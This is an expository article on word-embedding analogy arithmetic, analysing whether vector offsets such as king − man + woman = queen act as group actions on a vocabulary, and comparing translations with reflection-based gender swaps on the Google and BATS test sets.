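# Word-analogy vector offsets as group actions on vocabulary

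## Word vectors, analogies and group actions

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a word after training on a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so *France* lies close to *Italy*. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, then at Google, and several co-authors drew wide attention to a second regularity. Subtracting the vector of *man* from the vector of *king* and adding the vector of *woman* gives a result near the vector of *queen*. The difference between the vectors of two related words is called an offset. Adding the offset from *man* to *woman* seems to turn a male word into its female counterpart. Other offsets seem to put a verb into the past tense or lead from a country to its capital.

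In mathematics, a group action makes precise the idea of a reversible instruction that applies to every member of a collection. Familiar geometric examples include sliding a pattern, turning a wheel and reflecting a shape in a mirror. Adding an offset to a word vector looks like sliding, but judging how far the similarity goes requires knowing where the vectors come from and how a group action is defined.

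### From word counts to vectors

The raw material is a count. A program slides a window over the text, a few words wide on either side, and records which words fall near which others. Raw counts mislead, because *the* turns up next to nearly everything, so the useful quantity compares the count with chance. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, write this co-occurrence ratio as

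M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)),

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear together in a window and P(i) is the probability of word i alone. Suppose a text yields a million word–neighbour pairs. *Queen* is the word in 2,000 of them and *crown* is the neighbour in 1,000. Chance alone would bring the two together 2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. If they actually meet 16 times, M is 8.

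The logarithm of M is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For *queen* and *crown* it is ln 8, about 2.08. Words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts have a PMI of zero, and words that occur together less often have a negative PMI. Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, which causes problems in practice. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so doubling M always adds about 0.69 to the PMI. This is useful here because vectors combine by addition.

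The dot product and the cosine both compare two vectors. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so (3, 4) · (4, 3) = 12 + 12 = 24. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Both vectors here have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.96.

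A table of PMI values with one row per word gives each word a vector, but that vector has one entry for every possible neighbouring word. Word2vec and GloVe, the methods used in most of the research on analogies, compress this information into a few hundred numbers per word.

Word2vec learns word vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) proposed two models in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. CBOW averages the vectors of the four words before and the four words after a gap to predict the missing word. Skip-gram uses the middle word to predict its neighbours, up to ten words away. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions. Neither model has the hidden layer of an ordinary neural network, so training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day.

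Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced negative sampling, a way to train skip-gram with less computation. Each word gets one vector **w** for its role as a word and another, **c**, for its role as a neighbour. The model learns to distinguish real word–neighbour pairs from fake ones, with k fakes drawn at random for each real pair. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(**w** · **c**), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

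What does this training aim at? Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked it out. Take one pair whose dot product is x. Its n real occurrences push x up, and the fakes, which number k times the chance count E on average, push it down. The two forces balance when

n σ(−x) = k E σ(x).

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, the balance point is e^x = n/(kE) = M/k. Taking logarithms gives **w** · **c** = PMI − log k. For *queen* and *crown* with five fakes per real pair, the target is ln(8/5), about 0.47. The result is exact only when the vectors have enough entries to match every pair's target at once. With a few hundred entries, training only approximates the targets and allows larger errors on rare pairs than on common ones.

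GloVe fits the counts directly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from the words *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*. For *gas* the ratio was 0.085. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, it was close to 1. So the ratio isolates what separates the two words, and Pennington and colleagues wanted the difference of the two vectors to carry it:

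(**w**_ice − **w**_steam) · **c**_k = log [P(k | ice) / P(k | steam)],

for every neighbour k. Passing from a difference on the left to a ratio on the right takes a function that converts addition into multiplication, namely the exponential. They describe this step as a homomorphism (a structure-preserving map) between two groups, the real numbers under addition and the positive numbers under multiplication. Group theory therefore does figure in the design of GloVe, though the groups consist of numbers and have nothing to do with swapping one word for another. In its final form the method makes **w** · **c**, plus one adjustable constant for each word, match the logarithm of the raw count as closely as it can, and gives rare pairs less weight. The method is still in use: Stanford NLP, the research group that maintains it, offers vectors from 2024 alongside the originals.

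### The analogy test

The geometric idea is forty years older than word2vec. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that concepts are points in a space and that "A is to B as C is to D" holds when the arrow from A to B has the same length and direction as the arrow from C to D. The ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" is then the point C + B − A. They noted that the four points form a parallelogram.

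Their first illustration placed eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube, with coordinates of 0 or 1. *Son* was at (0, 0, 0) and *aunt* at (1, 1, 1), and the answer to "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" was the point (1, 1, 1), *aunt*. They then tested the idea on thirty mammals. The psychologist Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different each pair of animals was, and a scaling program had turned the ratings into positions in three dimensions. Students ranked four possible answers and put the one nearest the ideal point first 70.9% of the time. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that has complicated the human evidence.

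Rumelhart and Abrahamson had to get their distances by asking people. In 2013, Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig first showed that vectors trained on plain text, without labels for gender or grammar, surprisingly supported the same arithmetic. Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a model that reads text one word at a time. Mikolov and colleagues then built word2vec partly to make the arithmetic work better. To find the word that relates to *small* as *biggest* relates to *big*, they computed *biggest* − *big* + *small* and found that the word with the highest cosine to the result was *smallest*.

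Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, gave the procedure the name 3CosAdd and a notation that others have kept. Write the known pair as a and a*, and the third word as b. The answer is the word x that maximises

cos(x, b + a* − a),

where x ranges over the vocabulary except a, a* and b, which the standard test bars as answers. The reasoning behind it, as *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) puts it, is that offsets of one relation should be interchangeable. If *Paris* − *France* and *Beijing* − *China* point the same way, then adding either of them to *France* should lead to *Paris*.

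An example with invented two-entry vectors shows what counts as a success in the test. Suppose *man* is at (1, 1), *woman* at (1, 3), *king* at (4, 1) and *queen* at (5, 4). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (0, 2), and adding it to *king* gives (4, 3). No word has that vector, so the test looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with it. *Queen* scores (4 × 5 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 6.403), or 0.9995. *Prince* at (3, 1) scores 0.95 and *apple* at (−2, 1) scores −0.45, so the test selects *queen* and records a success.

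Yet these four points do not form a parallelogram, which would require a* − a = b* − b. The offset from *king* to *queen* is (1, 3), which is longer than (0, 2) and points in a different direction. The test requires only that no other word lie in a better direction, and this can be easy to meet when there are few words nearby.

Levy and Goldberg made the search less mysterious with a little algebra. When all word vectors have length one, as in Mikolov's experiments, maximising the formula is the same as maximising

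cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*).

3CosAdd selects a word that resembles b and a* but not a. One large similarity can outweigh the other terms. When the method was used to find the word that relates to *Baghdad* as *England* relates to *London*, it returned *Mosul* instead of *Iraq*. *Iraq* was slightly closer to *England* than *Mosul* was (0.153 against 0.130), but *Mosul* was much closer to *Baghdad* (0.755 against 0.631). Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that compares only the directions of the two offsets and ignores the words' positions. On Mikolov's questions its accuracy was 14.5%, against 62.7% for 3CosAdd. Their explanation is that such a rule, given *man*, *woman* and *king*, finds feminine words that need not be royal. A good part of 3CosAdd's accuracy therefore comes from favoring words close to b.

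### The Google set and BATS

Two sets of analogy questions recur throughout the research. Mikolov and colleagues published the first, usually called the Google set, together with word2vec. They listed word pairs by hand for fourteen relations and combined them into 19,544 questions, which they classed as semantic (8,869) or syntactic (10,675). Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is an error. On questions made up of common words, accuracy rose from 13.4% for vectors of 50 numbers trained on 24 million words of text to 50.4% for vectors of 600 numbers trained on 783 million words.

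The relations carry unequal weight because they have different numbers of questions. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) lists 506 questions for gender, the number produced by combining each of 23 pairs with the other 22, and 5,030 for capitals, across two overlapping categories. A model that does well on capitals can therefore get a good semantic score even if it does poorly on every other relation.

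Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS, to correct this. It has forty relations of fifty word pairs each, ten relations in each of four types:

- inflectional, for grammatical forms of one word (*follow* : *followed*);
- derivational, for new words built from old ones (*life* : *lifeless*);
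- encyclopedic, for facts about the world (*Athens* : *Greece*);
- lexicographic, for relations of meaning such as synonyms, opposites and parts (*car* : *engine*).

The paper reports 2,480 questions per relation and 99,200 in all, although matching each of fifty pairs with the other forty-nine would give 2,450 per relation. BATS accepts more than one answer where several are reasonable, so *dog* may lead to *canine* or *mammal*. For the grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues excluded words that a dictionary lists under more than one part of speech, such as *walks*, which may be a verb or a plural noun. The resulting test is much harder than the Google set. GloVe vectors averaged 80.4% on the Google set but scored 28.5% on BATS.

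| Relation | Google set | BATS |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | *boy* : *girl* (506 questions) | *actor* : *actress* |
| Capital and country | *Athens* : *Greece* (5,030, in two categories) | *Athens* : *Greece* |
| Plural | *banana* : *bananas* (1,332) | *student* : *students*; *wife* : *wives* |
| Past tense | *dancing* : *danced* (1,560) | *follow* : *followed*; *following* : *followed*; *follows* : *followed* |
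| Opposites | *acceptable* : *unacceptable* (812) | *clean* : *dirty*; *up* : *down*; *able* : *unable* |

Neither set includes a cyclic relation, such as the one from each month to the next. This is an awkward gap for a study of symmetry, because group actions are easiest to see in cyclic relations.

### Groups and what they act on

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the set. One member, the identity, leaves every member unchanged when combined with it. Every member has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. The operation is also associative, which means that when three members are combined in a given order, either neighbouring pair can be combined first.

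Shifts of a clock's hour hand form a group with twelve members, from "forward 0 hours" to "forward 11 hours". Forward 9 followed by forward 5 is forward 14, which on a clock is forward 2. Forward 0 is the identity, and the inverse of forward 5 is forward 7.

A group action connects the shifts, which form the group, to the hours on the dial, which form the set. *Group Actions* (Benedetto, 2025) defines an action of a group G on a set X as a function that takes a member g of G and an element x of X and returns an element g · x of X, subject to two rules. The identity must leave every x where it is, and applying h and then g must have the same effect as applying gh, their combination in the group. Each member of the group thus becomes a function on X. On the clock, "forward 5" becomes the function that sends 9 o'clock to 2 o'clock.

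The two rules restrict g in a way that is important for words. Since g has an inverse that must undo it, g can never send two elements to the same place, and it must reach every element. The instruction "go back to the last multiple of three" is a function on the hours, but it can't be part of a group action because it sends both 4 o'clock and 5 o'clock to 3 and so can't be undone.

The orbit of an element is everything the group can turn it into. The twelve hours form one orbit under the twelve shifts. If the group has only the shifts by 0, 4 and 8 hours, the dial splits into four orbits of three hours each, such as 1, 5 and 9 o'clock. The University of Manchester's *Group Actions* (2020) gives the example of the six symmetries of a triangle, which can move any corner to any other, so the three corners form a single orbit.

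Three kinds of map on the plane are candidates for representing a word relation. One is a translation, which adds the same vector to every point. For example, adding (0, 2) moves (4, 1) to (4, 3), and adding it again moves the point to (4, 5). A translation by a nonzero vector moves every point, and repeating it never returns a point to where it started. The inverse translation subtracts the vector.

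A rotation turns the plane about a fixed point. A quarter turn about the origin sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and four quarter turns return every point to where it started. Conrad shows in *Group Actions* that the cycle of the corners, 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1, fully describes a quarter turn of a square.

A reflection sends each point to its mirror image. If the mirror is the vertical axis of the plane, (x, y) goes to (−x, y), and points on the mirror don't move. In a space with more dimensions, the mirror is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. Reflecting twice returns every point to where it started, so a reflection is an involution, a map that undoes itself. Some rotations are also involutions, such as a half turn of the plane or a move forward 6 hours on a 12-hour clock. An involution and the identity form a group of two elements.

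The vocabulary can take the place of the dial. "Make it female" would send *king* to *queen* and *actor* to *actress*, and "make it past tense" would send *follow* to *followed*. Word2vec arithmetic carries out each instruction by adding an offset to a word's vector and picking the nearest word. Is either instruction an operation of this kind on words?

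## From a vector offset to a map on words

The equation *king* − *man* + *woman* = *queen* can express at least four claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next. Let **v** stand for the offset *woman* − *man*.

1. The vectors of *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* form a parallelogram.
2. Adding **v** is a map on the whole space of vectors.
3. Adding **v** and rounding to the nearest word is a map on the vocabulary.
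4. Such maps form a group that acts on words.

The parallelogram claim concerns only four points and requires *queen* − *king* to equal **v**. Vectors with several hundred decimal entries hardly ever match exactly, so the size of the mismatch matters. *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures it for each relation in the Google set by adding the average offset of all the pairs to the first word of each pair and comparing the result with the second word. For family pairs such as *boy* and *girl*, the average cosine was 0.859, which corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees. Despite this error, rounding to the nearest word gave the right answer for 91.3% of the pairs. Each pair had contributed to the average used to test it, which made the task a little easier.

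Adding any vector **v** is a map on the whole space. Subtracting **v** undoes it, and adding **u** and then **v** is the same as adding **u** + **v**, so the translations form a group and act on the space. This holds even if **v** is *banana* − *Tuesday*, so no corpus could refute it, and we learn nothing about language from it. Ethayarajh defines a word relationship as a reversible map f together with a set of word pairs (x, y) for which f(x) = y and f⁻¹(y) = x. Every translation is reversible, so the empirical question is which pairs it maps correctly.

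The rounding claim is about words rather than points. Once there is a rule for ties, every word gets an answer, so the procedure defines a function on the vocabulary. The claim can still be false because this function may not match the intended relation, and every word it maps incorrectly counts against the claim. The function must also map some words to themselves. Abe, Maehara and Sato (2021), in *Abelian Neural Networks*, mention the past tense of *split*, which is *split*, and the plural of *deer*. The standard analogy test can't give these answers because it excludes the input words. The excluded words vary by question, so strictly speaking the test doesn't define a single map on the vocabulary.

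The group claim is much stronger, because every map in the group has to be reversible on the vocabulary. It fails if any map sends two different words to the same word. Translations are reversible on points in space, and analogy tests often succeed on rounded answers for selected words. Neither fact shows that the maps are reversible on the whole vocabulary, though together they make it easy to assume so by accident.

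### Why a translation can't rearrange a finite vocabulary

Suppose that n words have different vectors **w**₁, …, **w**ₙ, and that adding **v** carries this set onto itself. The shifted vectors are then the old vectors in a new order, so the two lists have the same sum:

(**w**₁ + **v**) + … + (**w**ₙ + **v**) = **w**₁ + … + **w**ₙ.

The two sides of the equation differ by n**v**, so n**v** = 0 and therefore **v** = 0. So no nonzero translation maps a finite set of word vectors onto itself.

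The proof works for a vocabulary of 400,000 words and for the set {*man*, *woman*}. The offset takes *man* to *woman*, but it takes *woman* to a point one offset further on, not back to *man*. At best, a translation can carry one set of words onto a different set, such as some male words onto their female counterparts. This is only a partial action, which pairs words one-to-one between two parts of the vocabulary.

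No rearrangement of the vocabulary fits the translation better, on average, than leaving every word where it is. Under any rearrangement, each word has a miss, which is its shifted vector minus the vector of the word assigned to it. When the misses are added up over all n words, the word vectors cancel and n**v** remains. The average miss is therefore **v**, so the average length of the misses is at least the length of **v**. Leaving every word in place attains this minimum, because each miss is then exactly **v**.

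Comparing directions, as the analogy test does, changes little. Adding **v** turns a vector towards **v** unless the vector already lies on the line through **v**. If any word vector is off that line, adding **v** reduces the sum of the angles between the word vectors and **v**. It therefore cannot simply rearrange the directions, because a rearrangement would leave the sum unchanged.

### Rounding merges words

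Rounding maps every shifted vector to a word. This example uses an invented vocabulary of five words whose vectors all have length one, so the nearest word is also the word with the highest cosine. The offset *woman* − *man* is (0, 1.2), and the rule may return any of the five words, including the one it started from.

| Word | Vector | After adding (0, 1.2) | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | *woman* |
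| *woman* | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.8) | *woman* |
| *king* | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, 0.4) | *queen* |
| *prince* | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | *queen* |
| *queen* | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 2) | *queen* |

*King* and *prince* both map to *queen*, *woman* and *queen* map to themselves, and no word maps to *man*, *king* or *prince*. The input therefore can't be recovered from the answer *queen*. Subtracting the offset from *queen* gives (−0.6, −0.4), and the nearest word to that point is *prince*. Adding **v** and then subtracting it should leave every word unchanged, but it turns *king* into *prince*. This violates the rule that applying two steps in succession must give the same result as applying their combination.

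Any rounded offset that may return its input either leaves every word in place or merges some words, so the merging does not depend on the choice of example. Suppose the map sends no two words to the same place, so that it permutes the vocabulary. Each miss, the vector from the chosen word to the offset point, is no longer than **v**, because rounding picks the nearest word and the input word itself misses by **v**. The misses also average to **v**, because a permutation leaves the sum of the word vectors unchanged. Vectors no longer than **v** can average to **v** only if each one equals **v**, which means that every word stays in place.

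With trained vectors, the offset often maps a word to itself. When Abe and colleagues let word2vec return the words in the question, its accuracy on the Google set fell from 73.59% to 20.64%, because the computed point tends to lie close to one of them. The standard test excludes *man*, *woman* and the input word, but the five-word map still isn't reversible. *King* and *prince* still both lead to *queen*, and *queen* now leads to *prince*.

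### Proportions between four terms

Maybe a map is the wrong thing to look for. A separate line of research treats "a is to b as c is to d", written a : b :: c : d, as a relation among four items, with no instruction that applies to the rest of the vocabulary. (In this notation *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* are a, b, c and d.) Yves Lepage proposed axioms for such proportions between words. Prade and Richard (2026), in *From numerical proportions to analogical proportions between probabilities*, use three postulates:

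- a : b :: a : b always holds;
- if a : b :: c : d, then c : d :: a : b;
- if a : b :: c : d, then a : c :: b : d.

The last of these exchanges the middle terms. Swapping the two sides and exchanging the middle terms, as often as one likes, gives eight equivalent forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| a : b :: c : d | *man* : *woman* :: *king* : *queen* |
| c : d :: a : b | *king* : *queen* :: *man* : *woman* |
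| a : c :: b : d | *man* : *king* :: *woman* : *queen* |
| b : d :: a : c | *woman* : *queen* :: *man* : *king* |
| b : a :: d : c | *woman* : *man* :: *queen* : *king* |
| d : c :: b : a | *queen* : *king* :: *woman* : *man* |
| c : a :: d : b | *king* : *man* :: *queen* : *woman* |
| d : b :: c : a | *queen* : *woman* :: *king* : *man* |

If a and b are at the top corners of a square, with c and d below them, the eight equivalent forms of the proportion correspond to the square's four rotations and four reflections (Lepage and Couceiro, 2024, *Any four real numbers are on all fours with analogy*). This group of symmetries acts on the four places in the proportion, not on the vocabulary. The 24 possible orders of four words fall into three orbits of eight, so only three different proportions can be stated about the words (*Analogical Dissimilarity*, 2014). These differ in which word is diagonally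 opposite a.

The three postulates don't imply transitivity, which a map on words would need. If *man* : *woman* :: *king* : *queen* and *king* : *queen* :: *actor* : *actress*, then a single instruction "make it female" also requires *man* : *woman* :: *actor* : *actress*. Lepage and Couceiro argue that analogy in general requires only resemblance between the two ratios, not equivalence. Equality between offsets is transitive, but similarity need not be. If the second offset points 30 degrees away from the first, and the third points 30 degrees away from the second, the first and third can be 60 degrees apart.

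The fourth term may not exist either. In a vector space, a : b :: c : x always has exactly one solution, c + b − a, but Prade and Richard show that 0 : 1 :: 1 : x has none when the only values are 0 and 1, because x would have to be 2. The same happens on Rumelhart and Abrahamson's kinship cube. Adding the step from *son* to *daughter* to the point for *aunt* leads off the cube, because *aunt* is already female.

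*Solving morphological analogies* (2023) lists Lepage's axioms, one of which says that a : b :: a : x has only the solution x = b. For example, the answer to "*man* is to *woman* as *man* is to what?" must be *woman*. The standard analogy test doesn't allow this answer, so it breaks one of the least controversial rules about proportions.

Proportions don't need subtraction. Stroppa and Yvon (2005), in *An Analogical Learner for Morphological Analysis*, define them for any collection whose members combine associatively, such as strings of letters, where joining has no inverse. Four items form a proportion if they can be cut into the same number of pieces so that, at each position, the two middle items have the same two pieces as the outer items, in either order. For example, in *viewing* : *reviewer* :: *searching* : *researcher*, the outer words split into (nothing) + *view* + *ing* and *re*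 + *search* + *er*, and the middle words recombine these pieces as *re* + *view* + *er* and (nothing) + *search* + *ing*. When the fourth string is unknown, there may be no solution or several.

### When the middle terms can change places

For vectors the exchange of the middle terms is a line of algebra. If a − b = c − d, adding b − c to both sides gives a − c = b − d. The same holds in every commutative group, meaning one in which the order of combination makes no difference. Lepage and Couceiro (2025), in *L’analogie numérique revisitée et étendue, précisée, rétrécie ou agrandie*, define the proportion there by

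ab⁻¹ = cd⁻¹,

where b⁻¹ is the inverse of b. Multiplying both sides by bc⁻¹ gives ac⁻¹ on the left. On the right it gives cd⁻¹bc⁻¹, which reduces to bd⁻¹ because c may move past the other factors and cancel.

The argument fails without commutativity. Let the four terms be movements of the plane, where a does nothing, b is a counterclockwise quarter turn about the origin, and c is a reflection across the vertical axis. Following a with a quarter turn gives b, so following c with a quarter turn gives the fourth term, which takes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and then to (0, −1). If b and c are exchanged in the analogy, the fourth term is instead a quarter turn followed by a reflection. The turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the reflection leaves it there, so the two answers are different movements.

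Barbot and Miclet (2008), in *La proportion analogique dans les groupes. Application aux permutations et aux matrices*, keep the exchange as an axiom and accept the consequence. The fourth term must satisfy

d = ca⁻¹b = ba⁻¹c,

and when the two products differ there is no fourth term. They conclude that in a non-commutative group the question "a is to b as c is to what?" has in general no solution. *Analogical proportions* (2020) goes the other way and gives up the axiom. In its framework for general algebras, swapping the two sides is the only one of Lepage's axioms that always survives.

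Because vector addition commutes, the middle terms of a parallelogram analogy can be exchanged, whether or not the exchange holds in the language. If *follow* : *followed* :: *walk* : *walked* is a parallelogram, then so is *follow* : *walk* :: *followed* : *walked*. A constant offset for tense therefore implies that the difference between the two verbs is the same in both tenses. Rotations and reflections, the other candidates for a word relation, don't guarantee this.

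### Heaps: parallelograms without an origin

Calendar years show what kind of structure a parallelogram does need. Adding 1973 to 2013 gives nothing meaningful, but 2020 − 2013 + 1973 = 1980 is the year as long after 1973 as 2020 is after 2013. Mathematicians call a set with such a three-place operation a heap. Arroyo Paniagua and Facchini (2023), in *Heaps and trusses*, write the operation as [x, y, z] and require

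[x, x, y] = y, [x, y, y] = x, and [[x, y, z], u, t] = [x, y, [z, u, t]].

For vectors, [x, y, z] is x − y + z. In any group, xy⁻¹z satisfies the same rules, so non-commutative heaps also exist. The main example of a heap is physical space, where the sum of two points has no natural meaning until someone picks an origin, but the fourth corner of a parallelogram can be found without one. Picking an origin o turns the heap into a group. *Lie and Nijenhuis brackets on affine spaces* (2023) defines the sum of a and b as a − o + b, where o can be any point.

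The parallelogram claim is a statement in this language: *queen* = *woman* − *man* + *king*. Moving every word vector by the same amount, which is equivalent to choosing a different origin, doesn't affect whether the four words form a parallelogram. It can change the result of the analogy test, because a cosine measures angles at the origin. In the earlier example with two-entry vectors, the computed point was (4, 3), and *queen* at (5, 4) beat *prince* at (3, 1). Subtracting (4, 4) from every vector keeps all the offsets the same but moves the computed point to (0, −1), *queen* to (1, 0) and *prince* to (−1, −3). The cosine with the computed point is now 0 for *queen* and 0.95 for *prince*, so the test picks *prince*.

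A heap also has translations, the maps that send z to [x, y, z] for a fixed x and y, and Arroyo Paniagua and Facchini prove that they form a group. That group acts on the whole heap. It would act on a vocabulary only if the vocabulary were itself a heap, closed under the three-place operation. The twelve hours on a clock are closed in this way. For example, 9 − 5 + 11 is 15, which is 3 o'clock. A finite vocabulary of word vectors can't be closed under ordinary addition, because if it contains two different vectors x and y, it must also contain y − x + y, which is one offset beyond y, then a vector one offset beyond that, and so on without end. A relation that brings words back to where they started has to rotate or reflect them instead.

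## Gender swap as a translation, a reflection or a rotation

Swapping gender turns *king* into *queen*, and a second swap turns *queen* back into *king*. But adding **b**, the offset from *man* to *woman*, twice moves *king* by 2**b**, past *queen*. Subtracting **b** from *queen* would lead back to *king*, but choosing to subtract requires already knowing that *queen* is a female word.

Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, made this the starting point for a different method. They wanted to turn "He is a boy" into "She is a girl" by applying one map to each word of the sentence. For gender, the map has to do three things:

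- send every male word to its female partner;
- send every female word to its male partner;
- leave every neutral word, such as *person*, where it is.

A gender swap that returns every word to itself when applied twice is an involution, so together with the identity it would give a true group action on the words. It exchanges *king* and *queen*, which make up one orbit, and fixes *person*, which is an orbit by itself.

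An offset can do the same job only with a dictionary that gives each word's gender. The rule is then to add **b** to male words, subtract it from female words and leave the rest unchanged. If the parallelograms are exact, applying this rule twice returns every word to itself. But the rule combines three translations (by **b**, −**b** and zero) rather than using just one, and it needs the dictionary to determine which applies to each word. Ishibashi and colleagues point out that compiling such knowledge for every word and attribute takes a great deal of work.

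### How a mirror works

A reflection needs no dictionary, because a word's position relative to the mirror determines which way it moves. Let **a** be a vector at right angles to the mirror and **c** any point on the mirror. The reflection of **v** is

Ref(**v**) = **v** − 2 [(**v** − **c**) · **a** / (**a** · **a**)] **a**.

The fraction in the square brackets measures how far **v** is from the mirror, in units of the length of **a**. It is positive on one side and negative on the other. Subtracting that multiple of **a** from **v** gives a point on the mirror, and subtracting twice that multiple gives the mirror image. The image's fraction has the same size and the opposite sign, so a second reflection restores **v**. If **v** is on the mirror, the fraction is zero and the reflection leaves **v** unchanged.

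Ishibashi and colleagues mention another involution, the map that sends **v** to −**v**, but it fixes only the origin, so it cannot leave neutral words unchanged. A half turn in one plane is also an involution, and it reverses two directions where a mirror reverses just one. They worked with 300-dimensional vectors, so the mirror has 299 dimensions, and they assumed that neutral words lie on it. The words need not lie exactly on the mirror, because a neutral word close to it moves only slightly, and rounding the image to the nearest word gives the original word back.

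### One mirror or one offset

For a single mirror to fit a set of pairs, all the differences must be parallel to **a**, though they can have any length, and all the midpoints must lie on the mirror. A parallelogram requires the differences to have the same length and direction, but the midpoints can be anywhere. Three invented pairs in two dimensions show how these conditions differ.

| Pair | Mirror only | Offset only | Both |
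|---|---|---|---|
| *man*, *woman* | (−1, 1), (1, 1) | (−1, 1), (1, 1) | (−1, 1), (1, 1) |
| *king*, *queen* | (−3, 2), (3, 2) | (1, 2), (3, 2) | (−1, 2), (1, 2) |
| *uncle*, *aunt* | (−2, 4), (2, 4) | (4, 4), (6, 4) | (−1, 4), (1, 4) |

In the "mirror only" arrangement, the differences are (2, 0), (6, 0) and (4, 0), and every midpoint is on the vertical axis. With **a** = (1, 0) and **c** = (0, 0), the fraction for *king* is −3, so the formula gives (−3, 2) + 6 × (1, 0) = (3, 2), which is *queen*. No single offset fits all three pairs. For example, adding the offset from *man* to *woman* to *king* gives (−1, 2), which is four units from *queen*.

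In the "offset only" arrangement, adding (2, 0) works for all three pairs. No single reflection does, because the mirror would have to be a vertical line through all three midpoints, and the midpoints (0, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 4) don't lie on one. For example, the mirror that swaps *man* and *woman* sends *king* to (−1, 2) instead of to *queen* at (3, 2).

The translation and reflection conditions are equally strict. In both cases, one word pair determines the whole map. The translation's offset is the difference between the two words, and the reflection's mirror lies halfway between them. The second word of every other pair must then be at exactly the point where the map sends the first.

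When both conditions hold, the male words lie on one line and the female words on another, parallel to it. Adding (2, 0) and reflecting give the same answer for every male word but different answers for the others. The offset moves *woman* to (3, 1), while the reflection returns it to *man*. A neutral word at (0, 3) moves to (2, 3) under the offset and stays in place under the reflection. Questions that only go from male to female, like the family questions in the Google set, can't distinguish the two maps here.

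### Mirrors on trained vectors

Ishibashi and colleagues trained a small neural network to find **a** and **c** for each relation, using word pairs from the Google set, BATS and other sources. They had only 53 gender pairs, which they split into 29 for training, 12 for choosing settings and 12 for the final test. They also treated singular and plural, capital and country, and antonyms as swaps, so that *Tokyo* maps to *Japan* and *Japan* to *Tokyo*. The test sets for these three relations had 25, 25 and 290 pairs, respectively.

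A map's accuracy was the share of test words that it sent to the correct partner, after rounding to the nearest word in the whole vocabulary, including the input word. Stability was the share of 1,000 neutral words that the map left unchanged. The table gives the results on word2vec vectors, in percent.

| Map | Gender | Plural | Capital | Antonym | Stability (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mirror | 20.8 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
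| Word-dependent mirrors | 41.7 | 22.0 | 58.0 | 28.8 | 99.9 |
| Neural network without a mirror | 8.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 35.9 | 2.2 |
| One offset added to every word | 25.0 | 2.0 | 32.0 | – | 72.1 |
| One offset, direction supplied | 62.5 | 4.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Average offset, direction supplied | 12.5 | 0.0 | 36.0 | – | – |

"One offset" is the difference between the two word vectors in the single training pair that did best on the pairs reserved for choosing settings. "Direction supplied" means the experimenters told the program whether to add or subtract the offset. Antonyms have no offset scores because many words have several opposites and no single difference represents them.

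The gender scores are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the twelve pairs were tested in both directions. If so, a single mirror, which is a true reflection, got 5 of the 24 words right, and word-dependent mirrors got 10. The offset got 15 with the gender supplied and 6 when it was added to every word. Adding the same offset to every word can hardly get more than 12 right, because it moves half of them in the wrong direction. The single mirror could have got all 24, but it did worse than even this offset.

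High stability means little by itself, because a map that never changes any word would have a stability of 100% and an accuracy of zero. One reflection got these same scores on plurals and antonyms.

On GloVe vectors, a single reflection scored 12.5% for gender, 2.0% for plurals, 26.0% for capitals and 0% for antonyms. Reflections that vary by word scored 45.8%, 50.0%, 76.0% and 33.5%, in the same order. The vector offset, with its direction supplied, scored 50.0% for gender, 4.0% for plurals and 44.0% for capitals.

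These rankings are fragile because they rest on so few gender words. In the doctoral dissertation *Semantic Operations on an Embedding Space*, Ishibashi (2023) repeated the experiment with 48 gender test words. On word2vec, one mirror scored 22.9% and word-dependent mirrors 41.7%, much as before, but the offset with gender supplied dropped from 62.5% to 37.5%. It still beat one mirror, by a smaller margin, but no longer beat word-dependent mirrors.

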